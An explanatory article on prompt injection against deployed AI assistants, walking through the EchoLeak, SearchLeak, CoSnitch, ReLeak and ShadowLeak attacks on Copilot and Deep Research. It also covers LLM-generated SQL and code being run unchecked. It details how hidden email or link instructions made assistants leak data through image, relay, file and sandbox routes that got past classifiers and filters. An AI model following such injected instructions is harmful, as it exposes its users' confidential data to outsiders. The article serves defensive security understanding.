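# Security vulnerabilities of foundation models deployed with access to data and tools

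## What changes when a model is built into an application?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and that many products then reuse. The best known are language models, which take in text and produce text. On its own, such a model only returns an answer and has no access to mailboxes, files or passwords. Office assistants, coding tools and customer-support bots wrap the model in software that fetches documents for it, runs commands it outputs and often acts with somebody's login. The model and this software together form a deployed system, whose security is a separate question from that of the model alone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent (a system in which the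 model chooses and carries out a series of actions) with permission to write to a database.

An email that looks like an ordinary supplier invoice can also contain text, invisible to a human reader, written for any AI model that processes the message. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which one message carried a lure for the person and hidden instructions for the person's AI assistant. Barracuda also described an invoice whose hidden text instructed the model summarising it to add a false urgent item about a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

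If the clerk instead pastes the invoice into a plain chat window and asks for a summary, the worst the model can do is give a false answer. The summary may present the invoice as genuine and urgent, or give the attacker's bank details as the supplier's, and the clerk may pay. But the model can access nothing of the clerk's except the conversation, so the fraud succeeds only if the clerk pastes the invoice, believes the summary and makes the transfer.

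### One request through a deployed system

The clerk's employer then buys an assistant that sits inside the mail program. The clerk opens its panel, which is the interface, and asks what needs attention this morning. Before the model receives anything, the software adds a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's job and limits. It also fetches material that might help with the answer, a step called retrieval. Connectors supply this material. They link the system to outside services, such as a mail server or a file store, and usually hold the credentials needed to access the material. The context is everything the model receives for one answer, whoever wrote it.

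Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings and the public web among the sources for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant. According to Microsoft, after the model responds, Copilot may fetch more data, runs security, compliance and privacy checks, and generates commands for the application before showing the response to the user. Such checks are filters, which a product can place before the model as well as after it.

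A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a mailbox search. To call it, the model writes text in an agreed format that names the function and its input values. Ordinary code, not the model, reads that text and runs the function with the system's credentials. The result goes back into the context, and the model continues from there. An error in the model's output can therefore cause an unintended search, deletion or payment, rather than only showing a user incorrect text.

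According to Microsoft, Copilot can access only data that the individual user could already open. This sensible rule stops the clerk from reading the director's files through the assistant, but it doesn't protect against the hostile invoice. The clerk is allowed to open both that message and years of other correspondence, so the assistant may fetch both for a single answer.

### One stream of text

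The software passes the system prompt, the clerk's question and the invoice to the model in the same form, as tokens, which are fragments of words. Simon Willison, a software developer who has collected dozens of attacks of this type, wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything gets "glued together" into one sequence, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. He also pointed out that these systems are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and that this same ability makes them vulnerable to instructions in a fetched document.

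Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the program's command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A database is built to handle commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Defences that mark part of the text as data try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

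Chat models receive labels showing which parts of the text come from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train them to give some of these sources priority over others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how several models internally represent who is speaking. They found that this representation depends mostly on how a passage sounds, even when the label identifies a different speaker.

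A different architecture might better separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. A standard model gives a token the same embedding whether it occurs in an instruction or in data, such as a document. ASIDE gives it two embeddings, *e* in an instruction and *Re* in data, where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. The rotation adds no parameters, and the first layer already receives the token's role along with its meaning.

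The researchers then gave the modified models ordinary instruction training, without any examples of attacks. The models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than conventional ones on a measure of whether a model follows a stray instruction in the instruction part of its input but ignores it in the data part. Averaged across models, the success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. This is progress, but the protection is still much weaker than that of a parameterised query, which reliably prevents an attacker's input from running as a command.

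ASIDE also requires the application to know in advance which text is instruction and which is data. A mail program cannot always treat emails as data, because users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in them. For example, a clerk might tell the assistant to do what a colleague asked for in this morning's email. The colleague's request and the hostile invoice are both emails, so telling them apart requires knowing who sent each one and what the clerk meant to authorise.

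### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison popularised the name, an analogy with SQL injection, in 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, document or email that the software fetches, and so needs no access to the system.

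*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They also warned that an assistant could read a hostile email, look up personal data and send email accordingly. Using a test application that could read and send email, they showed that an injected message can spread from mailbox to mailbox.

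A jailbreak is a user's own input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. The user wants the result, and the rules are usually the vendor's. In the invoice example of prompt injection, the clerk wants nothing improper, and the hidden text works against the clerk. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms. In the 2025 essay, he explained that developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking ignore it, because they think a model that embarrasses its vendor is not their problem.

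Researchers still differ on how to use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept that a jailbreak can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only when the user's text imitates a more privileged source. For anyone assessing a product, the labels matter less than who wrote the text and whose data or authority it puts at risk.

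Once the clerk's assistant can read the mailbox, an attacker no longer needs anyone to paste in the invoice. Anyone who has the clerk's address can send an email that enters the model's context when the clerk asks about the morning's mail. That context now also holds other people's messages, so a false summary can use real suppliers and amounts, which makes it easier to believe.

The worst outcome at this stage is a leak of the mailbox's contents, which can happen even without a send function. Willison counts any outgoing web request as a possible way for data to leave, including requests made when an image loads or the user clicks a link. An interface that displays remote images or live links in the model's answers may therefore let a read-only assistant pass data to an outside server, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025. If the interface blocks all such requests,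 the worst outcome is again a false summary, though the model can draw on more information to write it than it could in the chat window.

### The confused deputy

Letting a model send information as well as read it introduces a problem much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, so Tymshare's programmers gave it permission to write in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there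 and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and did not find one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler a new permission. Checking file names would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that the compiler ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

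Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot pass one to the compiler.

An assistant that acts with its user's rights is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler. It receives text both from the clerk, who delegates authority to it, and from the sender of the invoice, who has no authority to delegate. If the invoice leads the model to call a tool, the mail server checks the clerk's permission and finds it valid, just as Tymshare's operating system did with the compiler's. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this the most dangerous pattern in agents. They want systems to track who authorised each action and which untrusted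 content influenced it.

The assistant's confusion is harder to fix than the compiler's, however. The compiler used one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could tie each to its proper authority. A language model processes the clerk's words and the attacker's words in one computation, and the resulting tool call doesn't show whose words led to it. This is why David C describes language models as "inherently confusable": Hardy's kind of deputy can be repaired, but the best available option for a model is to limit the damage its confusion can do.

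The potential harm rises sharply if the clerk's assistant can also send email. The invoice arrives overnight, and the assistant reads it when the clerk asks for a summary in the morning or when it sorts new mail on a schedule. In the worst case, the assistant searches the mailbox for whatever the hidden text specifies and mails it to the attacker from the clerk's own account. If that includes password-reset messages, the attacker can get into other accounts. The assistant can also write to colleagues and suppliers in the clerk's name. If it passes the hidden text along, their assistants will process it in turn. Greshake and colleagues described this kind of self-spreading message in 2023. David C estimates the impact by imagining that the attacker had direct access to the same tools and considering the worst that could happen.

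### Willison's three conditions

Willison's 2025 essay explains why the danger rises sharply when an assistant combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Together, they let an attacker steal data through the assistant. A plain chat window exposes the model to untrusted content but provides little of the other two. Connecting a mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, because the emails are confidential and strangers can add to them. Permission to send email adds the third, unless the assistant can already send data out through an image or a link.

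The essay lists affected products from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and GitLab in the weeks before June 2025, with Google, Amazon, Slack, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic in between. In one case, a single connector met all three conditions. GitHub, the code-hosting service, published a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for attaching tools to models. The server let a model read a public project's issue reports, which anyone can file, and open private code. The model could then expose the private material by publishing it in a proposed change.

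Willison reports that the vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This removed the third condition and left the model unchanged, which is consistent with the theory. But each fix blocks only the routes out of one product, so users who combine tools from several suppliers can recreate all three conditions even if no supplier has made a mistake.

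The account covers only the theft of data. An assistant with permission to delete mail can destroy records on a stranger's instructions even if no data leaves the company, and one that can change a supplier's bank details can lose the company money in the same way. The false summary in the chat window requires only untrusted content and a reader who trusts it. A product that lacks one of the three conditions is much safer from theft, but its owner still has to consider what an attacker could do with each of its tools.

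### What a test of the model misses

All three versions of the clerk's story use the same model and the same email. A test that sends hostile text to the model and counts how often it follows the instructions in that text would therefore give the same result for the chat window, the assistant that reads and the assistant that sends.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a deployment as a tuple (*M*, *C*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *H*): the model, the pipeline that assembles its context, the data it can reach, its tools, the authority that people delegate to it, and the human oversight around it. A model test examines only *M*. When a chatbot becomes an assistant that can send messages, *M* stays the same, but the context pipeline, data, tools and authority all change. Their risk score is a function of exposure, attacker feasibility, impact, the maturity of the defences and the ability to reconstruct events.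 They do not specify the function, so the score can serve as a checklist but cannot be calculated. Under these criteria, a jailbreak that often works on an isolated chatbot may matter less than an injection that rarely works on an agent with access to company mail.

The same attack success rate can imply a greater risk once a model is connected to a mailbox. If a model follows hidden instructions in 2% of hostile emails (an invented figure), the risk in a chat window is small for each email a user chooses to paste. With a mailbox connection, the attacker decides how many emails to send. If fifty reach the model and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a mail filter may stop most of them. The overall risk depends on the number of attempts and the filter as well as on the model.

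Laboratory tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that does badly in them may do little harm in a product that gives it no private data and no way to send data out. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore separate measures of the model, such as its refusal rate, from measures of the system, such as the rate of unsafe actions, unauthorised access to data and the time until somebody notices a problem. They ask evaluators to state the asset to be protected, the attacker's goal, the actions the system may take and what counts as success. For the clerk's assistant, that means sending the invoice to a test mailbox with the same permissions, filters and display settings as in daily use, then checking what left the mailbox.

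## How can an assistant leak the data it is allowed to read?

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers published a series of attacks in which Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked confidential data to an outsider even though it opened only what its user was allowed to open. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, explains that permission to retrieve a document for the user does not include permission to disclose it outside the organisation. Copilot is the best documented example of this kind of leak because researchers successfully attacked it several times and Microsoft confirmed their findings.

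### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the first of these attacks and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how a single email could make Copilot give away internal data. "Zero-click" means that the victim did nothing beyond using the product normally. The email took effect when an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question.

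Copilot answers only an organisation's own staff, but it searches mailboxes that anyone can write to, so the attack began by getting Copilot to retrieve an attacker's email. Retrieval software commonly splits long texts into passages, represents each passage as a list of numbers and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An attacker who sent a short message on one subject would have to guess what the employee was going to ask. Ravia's team found that one long message could be retrieved for questions on many subjects, because each passage had its own chance of matching. Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's retrieval engine, so the team had to find this out by testing.

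Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model, trained to detect injected instructions and keep them out of the context, but it missed the email. Business emails often ask the reader to do things, so a request meant for the model can look just like one meant for a colleague. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections for training such classifiers.

The model's context now held the email, the employee's question and any internal material Copilot had fetched to answer it. Acting as a confused deputy with the employee's permissions, the model followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive information it could find there. That information could come from the chat history, files, messages or details that Copilot loads at the start of a conversation, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope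 violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave inside the answer. A web address can carry data because whatever follows the domain name reaches the server at that domain, which can log it. To prevent this, Microsoft had Copilot remove outside links from its answers. But the filter caught only links written in the usual way, and the chat window also displayed links written in other ways. The employee would still have had to click such a link. However, the filter also missed images written in other ways, and a browser loads an image as soon as it displays the page, without a click.

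The remaining barrier was Copilot's content security policy, a list, enforced by the browser, of the domains from which a page may load material. The policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed several Microsoft services, including part of the Teams chat product that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

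The employee would have had little chance of noticing the leak. Copilot normally mentions the messages it used, but the model writes those mentions, so the hostile email could also tell it not to mention that email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says the result would have looked like a broken link or image.

Reddy and Gujral, who worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's article, Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document, or could extract only certain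 data, whereas EchoLeak had neither limitation.

### The fix and the two severity scores

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Microsoft deployed the full fix later that month, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told the press that nearly five months was on the "very high side" for fixing such a flaw.

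Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install to get the fix. Before the fix, as far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator setting would have stopped the attack. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database, a government catalogue that adds its own ratings to CVE records, lists it at 7.5. Both ratings have the same exploitability value, about 3.9 in CVSS version 3.1, because the attack worked over the network, had low complexity, and required no account for the attacker and no action by the victim.

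The database and Microsoft also disagreed on whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component's own security authority, which counts as a change of scope, and on whether the attacker can alter data as well as read it. The database recorded no change of scope and a loss of confidentiality only. That gives an impact of about 3.6, which is added to the exploitability value of 3.9 for a score of 7.5. Microsoft recorded a change of scope and a low impact on integrity, which raises the impact to about 4.7. The formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 when scope changes, so Microsoft's score is 9.3. The change of scope alone would have raised the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

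CVSS records contain these answers without the reasoning behind them. Microsoft's answer on scope fits Ravia's description, in which an outsider's email gains access to an organisation's files through the assistant. The database's answer is also defensible if Copilot and the data it may read are treated as a single system. The integrity rating is harder to explain, because Microsoft's official description of the flaw, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, mentions only the disclosure of information. CVSS predates these assistants, and its scope question depends on an analyst being able to tell where one security authority ends and the next begins.

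### One click on a genuine Microsoft link

*SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by Varonis, which sells data-security products, describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that finds material across a company's mail, calendars and files. Microsoft catalogued the vulnerability as CVE-2026-42824. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real site. The link also contained text for the search box, and Copilot followed that text as instructions, as if the employee had typed it. The attack needed no hostile email in the mailbox, and phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a Microsoft address.

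Microsoft had a safeguard against dangerous output here too. The software converted any page code in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text, but only after the answer was finished. Because the answer appeared piece by piece while the model was still writing it, the browser could request an image before the conversion began. The content security policy then failed as it had in EchoLeak, because it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine Bing, and a Bing image service fetched the outside address from its own servers.

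In Varonis' worked example, the attack stole the subject line of an email, which contained a security code. Varonis also lists salary data and acquisition plans as possible losses, but it infers these from how much Copilot can access, and the example does not show them being stolen.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own severity scale, but public copies of the CVE record differ on its score and on whether an attack requires user interaction. The copy in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, lists a score of 6.5 with user interaction required. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), which contains data from later in June, lists 7.5 with no user interaction. The user interaction rating accounts for the whole difference in score. Varonis' account supports the lower score because the victim has to click. STAR Labs' copy lists the flaw as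 not exploited.

Varonis' next attack, *CoSnitch* (2026), affected a different product, Copilot Personal. Users can connect this consumer assistant to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Varonis describes data leaving enterprises, which can happen when employees connect their work accounts to the assistant. Microsoft's public notice of the flaw lists only the web version of Copilot as affected.

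CoSnitch also began with a click on a genuine link. Normally, a link could fill in Copilot's input box, but the user still had to press Enter. An undocumented setting removed that step, so the attacker's text ran as soon as the page loaded. Varonis learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why skipping the confirmation was impossible. The injected text could then make Copilot search the connected accounts and send the results to an outside server through its ordinary function for fetching web pages. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

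Varonis also found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, text on the page could add an entry to Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The entry would influence later conversations until the user found and deleted it, and changing a password would not remove it. Unlike a leak, this lets an attacker alter what the assistant tells its user. Varonis demonstrated it by making Copilot describe a known vulnerability as harmless.

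Varonis reported the CoSnitch flaw (CVE-2026-24301, with a score of 8.8) in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, and Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had. Microsoft credited the Varonis researcher, one of its own employees and another researcher.

### ReLeak and Copilot's new abilities

Cato Networks, which sells network and AI security products, bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the former Aim team, now Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three began with an outside email that the victim did not have to open. Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, Microsoft's injection classifier missed it, and the model followed the email's instructions. The attacks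 differed in how they then sent the data out.

In the first case, CVE-2026-124115, the data left through an image. The browser's policy allowed a request to Bing but did not cover the second request, which Bing made to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the attack resembles SearchLeak, an earlier one that required a click. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, weeks after Varonis had publicly described Bing's role and announced that Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. Either the earlier fix had left a similar route through Bing open or a later change had created one.

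The second attack, CVE-2026-124132, used Copilot's ability to create documents. Copilot saved a file containing a link with the stolen data in it. Between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, Microsoft's servers contacted the linked address and thereby delivered the data. Nobody had to open the file. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. From the timing and technical details of the requests, they suspected that these came from an automated service that checks links for danger.

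The third, CVE-2026-78501, concerned the code interpreter, which Copilot uses to write and run small programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, these programs run in isolated virtual machines with no network traffic in or out, but Cato's researchers got one to send confidential data directly to an outside server. Tamilselvan explains that settings inside the machine controlled how programs connected, and that such settings cannot replace a block in the network itself. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but according to Antipov nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

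Microsoft fixed the interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that two of the three CVE records were still reserved when Cato published, meaning they had numbers but no public details. The interpreter flaw's CVSS score is 8.6, up from the 7.4 Microsoft first assigned. Changing user interaction from "required" to "none" in the CVSS formula would produce exactly that increase for a flaw of this type, so Microsoft may have come to accept that the attack was zero-click. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

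### When the data leaves from the vendor's servers

A company that monitors its own network could have recorded part of EchoLeak. The first request came from the employee's browser, although it went to a Microsoft address that most companies would trust. The request from Copilot's interpreter and those from Microsoft's document services did not pass through the company's network.

ShadowLeak showed the same problem in another vendor's product, OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that works through many sources and writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail. If a user asked it to research their mailbox, a hostile email there could make the agent put personal data from other messages in a web address and open that address with its own browsing tool. The attack didn't require an image to load on the user's screen, and the request left from OpenAI's servers, where the customer's firewall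 and web filters could not inspect it. The security company Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and Radware disclosed it in September.

The attack was zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak, because the user only had to give the agent a normal task. Interface safeguards, such as removing links or refusing to load outside images, would not have helped, because the leak happened before the agent delivered its report. A customer could have limited the loss by not connecting the mailbox. Once it was connected, detecting the leak depended on OpenAI's records and on whether the company examined them.

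CoSnitch probably also belonged to this group. Varonis reports that the attack continued even if the victim closed the tab immediately, and that the outgoing request looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page. An assistant that reads web pages on demand normally sends requests to new web addresses, so such a request is less suspicious than it would be from an accounting program.

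### What recurred, and what the fixes changed

| Attack | What the victim did | Safeguards that failed | CVSS score | From report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a normal question | Injection classifier, link filter, browser policy | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) | January to May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a Microsoft link | Output clean-up, browser policy | 6.5 or 7.5, depending on the copy | Fixed by 15 June 2026 |
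| CoSnitch | Clicked a Microsoft link | Confirmation before a prompt runs | 8.8 | December 2025 to 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Asked Copilot a normal question | Injection classifier, browser policy | None public at disclosure | July or August to 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated files | Asked Copilot a normal question | Injection classifier, control of background requests | None public at disclosure | July or August to 11 November 2026 |
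| ReLeak, code interpreter | Asked Copilot a normal question | Injection classifier, network isolation | 8.6 | July or August to 17 September 2026 |

In each of these attacks, the assistant acted on an outsider's text as if it were a user's request, and the data then left through a function that had a legitimate purpose. Several safeguards worked as built but covered too little. The browser policy restricted the browser but not what Teams or Bing did next, and the clean-up in SearchLeak neutralised the answer too late to stop the leak. Varonis points out that server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address, is more than a decade old. Prompt injection gave outsiders a new way to reach such flaws.

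An attack of this kind needs every step to work, so Microsoft could stop each attack by blocking a single step. It usually blocked the step that sends data out, as vendors have generally done. Reddy and Gujral describe how Microsoft also began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot processes it, and they mention reports of new options to keep outside communications out of some answers. These measures reduce the risk, and the second would prevent an email attack entirely wherever a customer used it. But with that option on, Copilot ignores messages from clients and suppliers, which are often what the user is asking about.

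After the fixes, the model still could not reliably tell an outsider's instructions from its user's. In 2026, emails from strangers still entered Copilot's context and could direct it. Copilot had also gained new features, and two of the three ReLeak routes used them. Blocking routes one at a time works only if the vendor finds new ones as quickly as it adds features. The return of Bing as a relay suggests that even a known type of route is hard to block completely.

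Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft stated in its advisories that it had fixed the flaws on its own servers, that customers did not need to do anything, and that it published the CVEs for transparency. The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft closed the reported routes before the researchers published, but the same classifier continued to miss hostile emails.

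The researchers have a commercial interest in making the risk look serious. Ravia's article on EchoLeak ends with a recommendation of Aim's own protective product, and Varonis invites readers of its articles to book a demonstration. Microsoft confirmed the flaws by fixing them and crediting the finders, so this interest casts little doubt on them. It is a reason for caution about broader claims, such as those about how many other products are vulnerable or whether existing defences are inadequate without the finder's product.

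The number of published attacks is also a poor measure of progress, because researchers could find more flaws in a product even as it became safer. More people are looking, and they have better tools. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents, under human direction, to write tests, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. The named attacks are not a full count either. Microsoft published a separate advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 7 May for another flaw, CVE-2026-26129. The better evidence for Cato's view is that an outside email could still take control of an answer eighteen months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

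Nobody has reported a real theft through any of the Copilot attacks in the table. How much this lack of reports tells us depends on who looked for thefts and what they could see. Microsoft runs the servers and can examine its own records, so its statements about EchoLeak and CoSnitch are useful evidence, though it did not publish the searches behind them. The public assurance about ReLeak comes from Cato, which does not run Copilot. Victims would have had little to report, because the attacks used valid permissions and left at most an odd-looking answer on the screen.

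## What goes wrong when the model's output is carried out?

In most of the Copilot attacks, the data left through something the product displayed or fetched. Many deployed systems also run a model's output as program code, send it to a database as a query, pass it to the operating system as a command or use it as the input to a tool. If the software acts on that output without checking it, anyone who can influence the model's text can influence what the software does. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the mistake as failing to validate the output of an AI component whose behaviour the product cannot directly control.

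### A database assistant

A recruitment website keeps its job postings and user accounts in a database, and a chatbot answers visitors' questions about them. For each question, the model writes a database query in SQL, a program runs it, and the model turns the result into a reply. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023) attacked a chatbot of this type built with LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software.

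On an ordinary website, visitors can trigger only the queries that a programmer wrote for its pages. The chatbot had no such limit because the model wrote the SQL, and its database account could open every table and run any kind of statement. A visitor with no database login or knowledge of SQL could therefore read other users' contact details, change someone's phone number or delete a whole table.

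Pedro and colleagues then added instructions forbidding the model to write queries that change data, and found ways around them. They also planted a record in the database that made the chatbot falsely tell later visitors that there were no vacancies. Limiting the database account's permissions helps, since an account that can only read job postings cannot delete users, whatever query it sends. Parameterised queries do not help, because in this product the model writes the whole command.

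Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe eight classes of old web flaw that an attacker can reach through a model. They give documented examples for five and construct the other three by analogy. They built a test application around one of the constructed classes, server-side request forgery, which SearchLeak had exploited through Bing, and ran five attack scenarios against seven models. The attacks worked far more often on some models than on others, although the flaw in the application was the same. A company that tests such an application with one model therefore cannot rely on the result after switching to another.

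Microsoft (2026) found two critical flaws of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. In a demonstration, an agent searched for hotels by city. The framework inserted the city name the model supplied into a line of code and ran it, so an attacker who controlled the name could add code. The developers had anticipated this and blocked a list of dangerous terms, but an attacker could reach the same functions without using those terms. The fix instead permits only a short list of safe operations.

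The other Semantic Kernel flaw was in a helper function that copied files from a sandbox, an isolated cloud environment where agents could run code, to the machine running the agent. A developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool, which let the model choose where on the machine to save a file. Nothing checked the location, so an attacker could get a program out of the sandbox and have it run on the machine. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on file locations for developers who call it from their own code.

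Missing authorisation can go unnoticed while outsiders cannot reach the unprotected part. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a service in AutoGen Studio, another of its agent tools, that accepted connections from the same computer without authentication. A hostile web page could reach the service through a browsing agent running on that computer. Microsoft found and fixed the flaw before the affected part appeared in a packaged release.

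### LiLCVE, a collection of 41 cases

AI software also contains many flaws that have nothing to do with a model's output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which it defines as flaws that an attacker can exploit only by involving a language model. A flaw that makes a program run hidden code while loading a malicious model file does not qualify, for example, because the model never has to produce anything.

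The researchers searched three public vulnerability databases for the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 records. Five researchers labelled each record independently, tracing the path from the attacker's input to the vulnerable operation, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 2,772 records unrelated to language models. The other 116 make up the LiLCVE dataset. The researchers judged that 75 of these were flaws in software built around language models but did not depend on the model's behaviour, and classed the remaining 41 as LLM-in-the-loop.

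| What the software did with the model's output | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran it as code or as an expression | 20 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 |
| Used it to choose a tool or fill in the tool's inputs | 7 |
| Displayed it as web content | 4 |
| Parsed it or passed it to another function | 3 |

The researchers left doubtful cases out of the group of 41, so the true number may be higher. The group also covers only open-source components, so it excludes hosted products such as Copilot.

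Of the 41 cases, 51.2% were rated critical, a larger share than in any comparison group. About half of the cases let an attacker run code, and such flaws tend to get high ratings in any software, so the ratings do not show that involving a model makes a flaw worse.

Ma and colleagues examined the developers' fixes to see where the flaws arose. A typical fix changed a single file, and every changed passage was at a boundary between the model and the rest of the program. The median fix changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other 75 flaws.

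The researchers then tested whether AI tools could write such fixes. They combined five repair tools with four models and counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every test attack and preserved the software's normal functions. On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and about 37% of the others. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the type of flaw. The tools repaired an average of about 10% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and about 36% with GPT-5.2-Codex. The best combination repaired 22 of the 41. Stronger models have come out since, so current tools can probably repair more.

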